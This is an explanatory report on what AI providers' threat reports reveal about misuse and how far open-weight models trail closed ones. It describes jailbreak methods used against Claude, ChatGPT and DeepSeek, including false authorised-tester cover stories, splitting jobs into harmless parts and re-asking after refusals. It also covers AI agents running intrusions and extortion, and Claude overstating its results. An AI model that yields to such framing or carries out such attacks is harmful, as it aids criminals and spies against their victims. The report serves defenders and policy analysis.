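# What AI developers learn about misuse from their own services before open-weight models catch up

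## What a model provider can see, and what open weights remove

A language model such as Claude or GPT is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the file and enough computing hardware can run the model. Developers release models in two main ways. In a closed deployment, the developer keeps the file and answers requests from its own servers or a partner's, so people can reach the model only through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the file, and anyone can download, run and alter it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed. The strongest open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), Z.ai (which makes GLM) and DeepSeek.

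A company that serves a model to users (a provider) can see some of what they do with it. Since 2024, providers have published threat reports that describe the misuse they found and the accounts they banned. The people behind those accounts, whom the security industry calls threat actors, include criminals, spies and propagandists. The reports help governments and other companies deal with these operations. Open-weight models tend to match closed ones within months, and nobody has a provider's view of what people do with a downloaded copy. Threat reports might therefore also show in advance what people will do with open-weight models once those are good enough.

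### What a provider holds

Every request to a closed model passes through the provider's computers, so the provider has the prompt and the model's output. From the account, it also has the user's email address, payment method, and the times and network addresses of their logins. Many people now use models as agents, through software called scaffolding that lets the model run commands, open files and browse the web over a long task. The provider then also has the tool calls, which are the model's instructions to the software, and usually the results.

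A model provider can learn a lot about what users are doing from their tool calls. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report, describes how a freelance team with ties to Russian research institutions used Claude to write software for attack drones. Anthropic could tell that the team was testing on real equipment because the sessions showed it loading code onto live circuit boards.

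A model provider can see less about individual users when they reach its models through another business. A company that builds an app on OpenAI's models may send all its customers' requests through one account. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that such companies attach a safety identifier to each request. This is a scrambled version of the username that lets OpenAI trace abuse to one person without learning their name. Some business customers also have arrangements under which the provider retains none of their data, and resellers and stolen API keys can hide who is making the requests.

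When someone runs a downloaded copy of a model, the developer's servers are not involved, so the developer sees no prompts, outputs or tool calls and has no account to close. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists monitoring, automatic filters, bans and the power to withdraw the model as the safeguards that are lost. The remaining safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo it easily. AISI's testers did not need to undo it, because when DeepSeek's V4-Pro model sometimes declined a hacking task, they could get past the refusal by asking again a few times.

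Some use of open-weight models stays visible because many people reach them through a hosting company or the developer's own website, and those firms can keep logs like any other provider. The largest open-weight models also need data-centre hardware, but smaller ones can run on a consumer graphics card. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list from a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models of that size match the best closed models within a year. A threat actor who wants privacy can therefore have it, but has to buy or rent machines or settle for a weaker model.

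In one case in Anthropic's September report, a defence researcher in China used Claude to build software for electronic warfare, which means jamming and deceiving an enemy's radar and communications. The researcher also connected the software to a self-hosted model on an internal network. Anthropic could see that connection, but it couldn't see anything the researcher typed directly into the other model, because that text never reached Anthropic's servers.

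### How a threat report comes about

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Other providers' methods differ in detail, but these steps are a fair guide to the work behind a published case.

A provider may first learn of misuse from automated tools, its enforcement staff, a tip from an intelligence partner, or public information. The automated tools include safety classifiers, which are separate models that score an exchange for signs of a particular kind of harm. A high score can block the reply, send the account to a human reviewer, or both. OpenAI uses both dedicated moderation models and its general-purpose models for this work. Account data supplies other signals. When Anthropic's systems detect signs of unauthorised resale, or of a user in a country the company does not serve, they can require proof of identity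 and block anyone who does not provide it.

Classifiers work best when a single exchange reveals misuse. Often none does, and the provider needs the account's history to connect ordinary requests with evidence of their purpose. Anthropic found a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who was using Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, including German-made magnetometers, through intermediaries in China and Hong Kong. The manager asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, and Anthropic acknowledges that each request looked mundane by itself. But the manager also used Claude to write briefings to a director, which openly described the work as a way around European trade controls.

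Investigators work by reading this history. In the electronic-warfare case, they found a suite of about 16 modules that went through 12 versions. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, air bases and Patriot missile batteries. Investigators also try to judge uplift, meaning how much faster, larger or more harmful AI made an operation. Anthropic looks at speed, scale and depth. Investigators have to infer uplift from logs because nobody ran the same operation without AI for comparison, so these judgements deserve less confidence than a count of modules or accounts.

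Providers work out who is responsible for misuse from account data and from what users reveal. Anthropic used account metadata and content flagged by its safeguards to link the electronic-warfare researcher to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. It was more cautious about the drone team, whose members claimed to have money from Russia's Ministry of Defence. Anthropic could not verify the claim and concluded that they were freelancers rather than an arm of the state. It linked nine accounts to the group, eight of which had done only ordinary freelance work.

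Then the provider bans the accounts. The person can still open another, so in the procurement case Anthropic also set up monitoring for new sign-ups. The person may also move to another company's model or to an open-weight one, a shift known as displacement, and the provider then usually loses sight of them. In the step it calls "strengthen", Anthropic uses the findings to improve its classifiers, policies and product safeguards. Outsiders benefit only from the last step, in which Anthropic shares findings "when relevant" with governments, security partners and the public.

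Much of what providers share about hacking consists of indicators of compromise and techniques. An indicator of compromise is a concrete trace of one operation, such as a web domain, a network address or the signature of a malicious file. Defenders can load a list of indicators into their security software and search for matches the same day. A technique is a recurring way of carrying out one step of an attack, such as stealing the passwords saved in a web browser. Indicators are easier to use but become outdated sooner, and AI has sped this up. The September report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, which made the old file signature useless. The group had less reason to stop stealing browser passwords, and defenders can watch for that regardless of which model wrote the code. The techniques in a threat report are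 therefore likely to matter more than the indicators when attackers use open-weight models.

### The early-warning argument

The idea that closed deployment protects the public is older than the threat reports, and at first it was about control and had little to do with warning. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that a developer that serves a model from the cloud can set rules, watch for violations, block violators, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. A developer that hands over the software has no direct way to monitor or police its use, and can't take it back if people use it in harmful ways. This matters because nobody can forecast very well what people will do with a new technology.

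Shevlane doubted that any halfway release would work. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online could use it fully. In Shevlane's account, monitoring serves to enforce rules, and what the developer learns from it is a by-product.

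*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what OpenAI learned from two years of offering GPT-3 through an API. The company had expected political disinformation to be the main problem and had built its rules and detection around similar risks. It went on to stop hundreds of actors who wanted GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of the model's output, because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then showed that such caps had little effect on violations, and the company came to think that short posts boosting misleading content could be the greater danger. Laboratory tests alone probably would not have revealed this.

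The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a later OpenAI statement that makes this lesson a principle called "iterative deployment", which means releasing models in steps, learning from each how people misuse it, and giving society time to adapt. Anthropic goes furthest in its September 2026 report. It writes that providers will continue to gain "visibility into real-world use that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack", and that such early insight creates an opportunity for policy and, in extreme cases, for law enforcement. This is a large claim to make at the end of a chapter on biological research, a field in which governments have been looking for weapons programmes for decades.

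Both companies sell closed access, so they benefit from the argument that it makes everyone safer. Shevlane had already addressed the related complaint that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that if everyone has an unrestricted copy, nobody has a say over how others use theirs. His reply is reasonable on control but less helpful on warning the public about misuse, because the company that gathers the evidence also decides what to publish. Open weights also have benefits, which AISI lists as private hosting, adaptation to special tasks, a model that no company can change or retire, and safety research that needs the weights.

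A threat report can warn about open-weight models only if three things happen in order. First, threat actors must use closed models before open ones. They have a reason to, since the best models are closed, and many in Anthropic's report disguised their location to get access. But a careful operator, or one whose task needs only last year's capabilities, can start on open weights and never appear in any provider's logs. Second, the provider must notice the misuse, and the magnetometer emails show that it can have the traffic and still miss it. Third, the people who could act must hear about it in time. Open-weight competitors start catching up the day a closed model comes out, so the warning gets shorter with every week that misuse goes undetected or the provider spends investigating and drafting the report.

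Finally, the finding must still hold once the misuse moves to open models. A stolen-password technique probably carries over, but a long automated break-in may not if the open model fails partway through. Banning accounts certainly does not carry over as a defence. If any of these conditions is not met, the report is no use as a warning about open models, though it may still have improved the provider's safeguards or helped a victim.

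### How far open weights trail closed models

How long developers have to learn from misuse of their own services depends on the open-weight lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to seven months. Much of the variation comes from different measures and stricter or looser definitions of a match.

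Epoch AI compared models on an index of general ability that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. To allow for statistical error, Epoch recalculated the index scores many times from resampled test results. It used a generous standard, counting the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the runs. If the open model has to score higher outright, the gap is six months.

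Epoch gives two reasons why even that estimate may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests, and closed developers do not always release their best models. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so open models have not been catching up in general ability.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at about 4.4 months using a different method. It uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a task takes a human. Closed models manage tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models do. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, and at that pace it grows by a factor of 1.74 in about 4.4 months.

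Figures for how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones really describe only the best one or two open models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score on a general index to when the weights of an open model with the same score became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, had the shortest lag, at 64 days, and matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December Raschka put the same model at 93 days, because this kind of lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

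General ability only loosely indicates a model's potential for misuse, but AISI tested hacking directly in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically trained novice could do to ones that need an expert. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. The second was the cyber range, a simulated network that the model must break into step by step without help. On a range called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months earlier in November 2025.

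AISI's headline lag of four to seven months combines those two results. AISI compares it with a lag of six to ten months from its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and the simulated networks have no active defenders. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best model at hacking even when new. Open models seem to trail most on long, self-directed attacks. The open models are also much cheaper to run. A full attempt on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

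Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with the best American models but did not close it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models managed it about 20 times.

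The two institutes did not estimate how many months this difference in scores represents. They tested the closed models with safeguards switched off, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so the practical difference for a criminal with ordinary access to both would be smaller than these scores suggest.

The autumn figures are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch index of hacking ability and placed GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that index in mid-October, six to seven months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot had announced that it had reduced the new model's offensive abilities before release. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) still found the model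 level with Anthropic's best from June on three new ranges with stronger security measures. The weights had been released in November, about five months after June, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since its July estimate.

The best current estimate of the lag in hacking is four to seven months. The Kimi model that was two months behind in general was about five months behind in hacking. Neither number should be assumed to hold for biology or propaganda, and AISI warns against extending its results to other abilities. Open-weight models may have caught up long ago on tasks that older models already do well, such as writing a plausible scam message. A model can also be dangerous without matching the best ones. Later in October, a team at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working one-click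 attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

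## The first disclosures, February 2024 to October 2025

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly described how five government-linked hacking groups had used OpenAI's models. OpenAI closed the groups' accounts, and both companies concluded that the models had helped only a little. OpenAI and Google still reached much the same conclusion in 2025. Open-weight models caught up with GPT-4 in the middle of that period, so there is now some evidence on whether the conclusion held once anyone could download a model of that class.

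### Five state-linked groups

Microsoft started with hackers it already knew about. According to its *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), Microsoft tracks more than 300 threat actors, including 160 that act for states, by the servers and online identities they use. It collected activity from servers it had already tied to these groups and passed the details to OpenAI, which looked for misuse on its own platform. This method is good at identifying who is behind an account, but it can't find a group Microsoft doesn't know about.

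All five groups wanted help with routine programming. Three also wanted help with phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files.

| Group | Linked to | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Research on satellite communications and radar imaging; basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Names of experts and think tanks that study North Korea; phishing text; explanations of known software flaws |
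| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Phishing emails, one of them aimed at prominent feminists; app and web code; ways to switch off antivirus software |
| Charcoal Typhoon | Chinese state | Research on companies and security tools; debugging; translation; commands for use inside a breached system |
| Salmon Typhoon | Chinese state | Translation of technical papers; questions about intelligence agencies and public figures; ways to hide a running program |

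Little of this needed a language model. Microsoft compared Salmon Typhoon's questions to search engine queries, and the model declined when the group asked for code that looked malicious. Microsoft reported no "particularly novel or unique" techniques and no significant attacks that used the models. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that the cases matched the results of its earlier tests with outside security experts, who had found that GPT-4 gave attackers only limited, incremental help beyond what public non-AI tools already allowed.

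OpenAI published the cases anyway, partly because what the most skilled attackers try now may show what others will do later, even if the skilled attackers get nothing useful from the model.

### The same finding a year later

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) covers many more groups. Google looked for known state-backed hackers among the users of its Gemini chatbot and found groups from more than 20 countries, including more than 20 Chinese groups, more than ten Iranian ones, nine from North Korea and three from Russia. The Iranian groups used Gemini most. Chinese hackers asked questions like those of an IT administrator, but about other people's networks. One group asked how to install an Outlook add-in on every computer without the users noticing.

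Hackers made only half-hearted attempts to get round Gemini's safeguards. They pasted in jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules) that they had found online and added a line asking for malware. One group asked for a program to flood a website with traffic and left after Gemini refused. Google concluded that AI let attackers work faster and at higher volume but had not given them new capabilities.

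A provider can learn a lot from an account even when its models give the user almost no help. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* described accounts with possible links to North Korean hackers. The models either refused their requests or gave them no new information. But while debugging code for attacking Macs, one user pasted in the web addresses where the group kept its malicious programs, which security companies did not appear to know. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several companies' products now detect the files.

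OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. The total includes scams, covert influence operations and government surveillance projects as well as hacking groups. They wrote that threat actors continued to "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster, and were not gaining new offensive capability from OpenAI's models.

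### Three hacking cases

The hacking cases in OpenAI's 2025 reports show what the company based this judgement on. Its June 2025 report of the same name described a Russian-speaking malware developer who took unusual care to avoid notice. The developer opened each ChatGPT account with a temporary email address, used it for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, and then abandoned it, so no single account's history would have revealed much.

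The finished program, which OpenAI named ScopeCreep, posed as a popular tool that puts a crosshair on video gamers' screens. It stole passwords and login cookies from the victim's browser, set Windows Defender to ignore it, and sent the developer a Telegram message for each new victim. None of these abilities was particularly new. OpenAI's automated detection found the accounts, though the company doesn't explain how it connected them. The developer had pasted in error messages and code that exposed the servers controlling the malware. OpenAI got the code-hosting company to take the fake tool down, and saw no sign that it had spread widely.

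OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a case study from October, describes a second group of Russian speakers, whom OpenAI linked to criminal gangs through their posts in a Telegram channel. They were building a remote-access trojan, a program that secretly gives an attacker control of someone else's computer, along with tools for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. ChatGPT refused when they asked outright for an exploit or for software that records keystrokes. So they asked for parts, such as code to run a program from memory without saving it to disk, read a browser's stored passwords, or monitor the clipboard. Each part can have an innocent use, and OpenAI thinks the group probably assembled them elsewhere.

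OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT gave the group anything unavailable in public sources. OpenAI could assess the parts ChatGPT supplied but could not verify what the group did with them elsewhere. Even without gaining a new capability, the group could still have worked much faster.

The third case involves hackers who appeared to work for Chinese intelligence. Their targets included Taiwan's chip industry and American universities and think tanks. OpenAI's full October report describes them as competent but unsophisticated. They used ChatGPT to write polite emails in Chinese, English and Japanese under the names of invented academics, but left implausible contact details in the signatures. They discussed in detail how to encrypt their malware's traffic, but protected that traffic with a single fixed key.

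These hackers also looked into using DeepSeek to automate the phishing, apparently by having a model read web pages, compile a list of targets and write something to interest each one. OpenAI could not tell whether they went ahead or which model they used if they did.

### After open models reached GPT-4's level

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that no open-weight model matched it on a benchmark called WeirdML until Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. This lag of more than a year is much longer than Epoch AI's three-month average for 2023 to 2025.

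Other tests put the date later. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* averaged four benchmarks, scaled so that the best result was 100. Llama 3.1 405B scored 86, ahead of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo at 75.7. Open models roughly matched GPT-4o, GPT-4's successor, only in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open-weight reasoning model, followed in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the time of R1's release.

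Defenders who read the February 2024 disclosure had between five and ten months before a comparable open-weight model existed. That estimate is too long for the simplest requests, because weaker open models could probably already translate a paper or write a short script.

If the finding of modest gains was right, the new open models should have led to more phishing and faster programming, but not many new kinds of attack. Security companies can check this better than AI providers can, because they see attacks regardless of which model the attackers used. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* quotes researchers at two of them, SentinelOne and Check Point, who said Google's findings matched their own. Sergey Shykevich of Check Point said his company had not yet seen AI produce sophisticated or previously unseen malware. But they were speaking in January 2025, six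 months after the release of Llama 3.1 405B and days after that of DeepSeek-R1, so we can infer little about R1's effects from what they said.

Some later evidence came from outside the AI companies, when the security firm Volexity studied the Chinese phishing group from the victims' side and concluded that it was using language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* reports that the group's malware went through five variants, from a basic command shell to encrypted web connections. OpenAI had seen its banned users ask for help with that kind of upgrade. In at least one case, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The evidence from both companies shows a group improving ordinary tools, which is consistent with the earlier reports.

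Other evidence from 2025 fits the finding about GPT-4-class models less well. Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* dates the first practical use of language models inside active malware to that year, and names LAMEHUG, which it attributes to Russia-aligned hackers. Putting a model inside malware is a new technique, even if the attackers' goals were familiar. In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to carry out much of an extortion campaign, but this case does not count against the finding because the model was closed and well ahead of GPT-4.

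Nobody can finish this test, because providers saw hackers' use of open-weight models only by accident. In February 2025 OpenAI described a group, probably in China, that was building a tool to monitor social media for protests against the Chinese government. OpenAI knew about the tool because the group asked ChatGPT to debug the tool's code. The code mostly called Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from the same family as the 405B model, through a program for running models on one's own machine. OpenAI couldn't tell whether anyone had deployed the tool. The group had not needed to wait for an open model as good as GPT-4. In the June report, users of accounts connected to two Chinese hacking groups, Vixen Panda and Keyhole Panda, asked for help setting up local copies of models such as DeepSeek.

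Google found only three Russian state-backed groups using Gemini, and most of their use looked harmless. It suggested that Russian hackers might be avoiding Western platforms to escape monitoring, perhaps by using Russian tools or running models themselves, but said they might also have just preferred another Western model. If they were running their own models, the finding of modest gains is based on the hackers who cared least about being monitored.

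The reports also describe models that refuse some requests. An open-weight model of equal ability, with its refusal training removed, might have given the Russian-speaking malware developers a complete program instead of the parts they got from ChatGPT. But Alex Delamotte of SentinelOne pointed out that attackers can speed up their work a great deal with code that breaks no rules, which suggests that refusals were not hindering them much.

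The finding probably held for new capabilities through 2024, since the security companies saw no jump in what hackers could do. There is hardly any evidence on speed and volume, because none of these reports measured how many more phishing emails or malware versions hackers produced with AI than without it.

### Why a small gain was still a warning

The finding that AI gave hackers little uplift was useful to defenders. They could expect better phishing in more languages and faster repairs to familiar malware, and Microsoft accordingly advised them in 2024 to keep up basic protections such as multifactor login. The reports also describe help that hackers sought but did not get. A Chinese group, for example, failed to get Gemini to help it reverse-engineer Carbon Black, a product that detects intruders on company computers. A better model might be able to help, and the makers of such products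 now know that hackers are trying to use AI this way.

The June 2025 report describes a request from a user connected to Vixen Panda or Keyhole Panda who was researching how to automate break-ins. A model would read the results of a network scan, write the next command, receive the output and continue. OpenAI found no new capability in this group of cases, and it may well have been right about the models those hackers had. But the request looks more important in hindsight, because later AI-run intrusions used the same loop.

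The finding stops being reliable when models improve, because it describes what people could do with one generation of chatbot while doing most of the work themselves. The companies knew this. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote in Google's *AI and the future of national security* that defenders were "still ahead — for now". In 2023 Emerald Sleet had asked a model to explain Follina, a publicly known flaw in a Microsoft support tool. By October 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox fixes into working attacks. Both start from published information about a flaw, but anyone relying on the 2024 judgement would have been badly unprepared for what GLM-5.3 could do.

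A finding about GPT-4 applies to open-weight models only while they are no better than GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 surpassed GPT-4 on reasoning tasks in January 2025, eleven months after the first disclosure. The October 2025 finding went out of date even sooner, when Google (2025) reported on 5 November that attackers had gone beyond using AI for productivity gains and were using new AI-enabled malware in live operations.

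## AI-run intrusions, from the first cases in 2025 to wide use in 2026

During 2025, some hackers stopped asking models for pieces of code and began having them carry out the break-ins. In August, Anthropic described a lone extortionist who did this, and in November it described a Chinese espionage group that did the same. By September 2026 it had found spies, criminals and a political activist working in much the same way.

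### One extortionist, at least 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it unless they paid. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, writes and runs commands on the user's computer. In about a month, the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

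The criminal kept a file of instructions for Claude Code to use in every session. It contained a cover story that the user was an authorised security tester, along with preferred methods and rules for ranking targets. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find weak ones and collected passwords inside the networks the criminal entered. It also disguised hacking tools to evade antivirus software, and produced a new disguise when one failed.

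The criminal also left some of the business decisions to Claude Code. It chose which data to take and used victims' financial records to decide how much to demand. Demands started at $75,000 in Bitcoin and occasionally exceeded $500,000. Claude Code also wrote "profit plans", which compared blackmailing the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing the individuals named in the data.

Anthropic did not say how many victims paid. It banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this kind of activity and sent technical indicators to partners. It expected more criminals to work this way as AI reduced the skill they needed.

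### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002 (GTG-10002 in its September 2026 report). Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) on 13 November, as a full report and a shorter web summary. The group had targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

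The group had built scaffolding in which Claude split an intrusion into small jobs and handed them to sub-agents. Connectors let the sub-agents run ordinary open-source security testing tools. The agents recorded their findings in writing, so an operator could stop and resume days later or pass the work to a colleague. Anthropic saw evidence that the group gave some of its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

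Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got around this by claiming to work for a security company that was testing its clients' defences, and each small job looked harmless by itself. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress on 17 December that the group also divided the work among many accounts and connected through a network that hid its location (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

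Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, preparing and launching an attack, and exploring the target's network. The operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a victim's database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on the same task.

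People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attack, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and which data to take. Anthropic estimated in its web summary that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign. Graham's preliminary estimate was that one operator with Claude could do the work of a ten-person team. Like other judgements of uplift, this estimate is based only on logs.

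Claude often overstated its results, reported passwords that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

According to Graham's testimony, Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. An automated system flagged it, and investigators then spent ten days tracing and banning accounts and notifying the affected organisations. They based the attribution partly on the group's network and targets. The operators also kept Chinese office hours, with a lunch break, and observed Chinese national holidays. The public learned of the campaign about two months after Anthropic detected it.

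### What security researchers doubted

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the November report, mainly because Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. Murray (2025) explained in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that an organisation can't check whether the same group has broken into its own network without them. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes the British researcher Kevin Beaumont, who wrote that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and defenders already had ways to detect them. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Another researcher, Daniel Card, called it a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

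Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has sharing agreements, but did not want to give them to the general public. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI developers. This is a fair answer for companies with such an agreement, but an organisation without one got nothing it could search for unless Anthropic had already identified it as a victim.

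Other critics doubted that Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had stepped in. Klein's account supports some of this. He said that people had built the scaffolding, which he called the hardest part of the system, and that Claude waited for a human review between scouting a target and testing its defences.

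Klein called the operation "not fully automatic", while Anthropic's web summary described a large attack "without substantial human intervention". Both descriptions can be accurate if they refer to different parts of the operation. The 80–90% figure covers tactical work during the intrusions, so it probably leaves out building the scaffolding. A group without good programmers could not have reached the point where the model took over the tactical work.

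Anthropic also got the speed of the attack wrong at first. Its web summary gave the rate as thousands of requests per second, and a day later Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even after the correction, Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, repeated the original figure in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, his account of the December hearing.

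Some researchers doubted that a model could do the work. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. Researchers cited in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* had found that agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input. They also thought agents were not much better at automating attacks than decades-old hacking tools.

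These doubts about ability look weaker now. By mid-2026, the strongest closed models completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack without help in most attempts. Models were weaker in September 2025, so this does not prove what Claude did then. But CyberScoop notes that earlier that year, researchers at New York University had automated large parts of a ransomware attack using a publicly available OpenAI model. Anthropic's account was therefore plausible, even though outsiders could not verify the details.

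Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model when they had private ones and Anthropic was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. Graham offered a simpler explanation, that the hackers probably chose Claude for its advanced coding and agent abilities. He also argued for limits on chip sales to China, because Anthropic could catch the group only while the group depended on an American model. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from such limits, but later cases support his explanation of why the hackers chose Claude. Russian spies also used Claude in 2026, and they had no obvious reason to want publicity.

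### The same way of working in 2026

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a report on operations it had disrupted since December. It concluded that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of actor it investigated, which for hacking meant state groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases and, as Martin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, gave no overall figures for misuse. The cases show that each kind of actor can work this way, but not how many do.

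The most detailed case involving a state group is that of GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic found the group consistent with Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out the design and the suppliers of its parts. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a North African government authority.

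AI agents set up the web domains for the group's phishing, sent the messages and watched for people who fell for them. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen logins and copied victims' cloud files without human involvement. The human operators stepped in mostly to edit the agents' written instructions, though they still chose each target.

Outsiders could check part of this account. The group had broken into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used them to send malware to travellers. Microsoft had published its own investigation of this method in July. According to Martin, Microsoft linked the activity to a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard. Critics of the November 2025 report had wanted this kind of outside evidence.

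The criminal case, GTG-50014, involves several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing large datasets and threatening to leak them. One French-speaking operator used ten rented cloud servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. Most of the operator's confirmed breaches began with credentials found in these searches or in a similar search for developers' access tokens.

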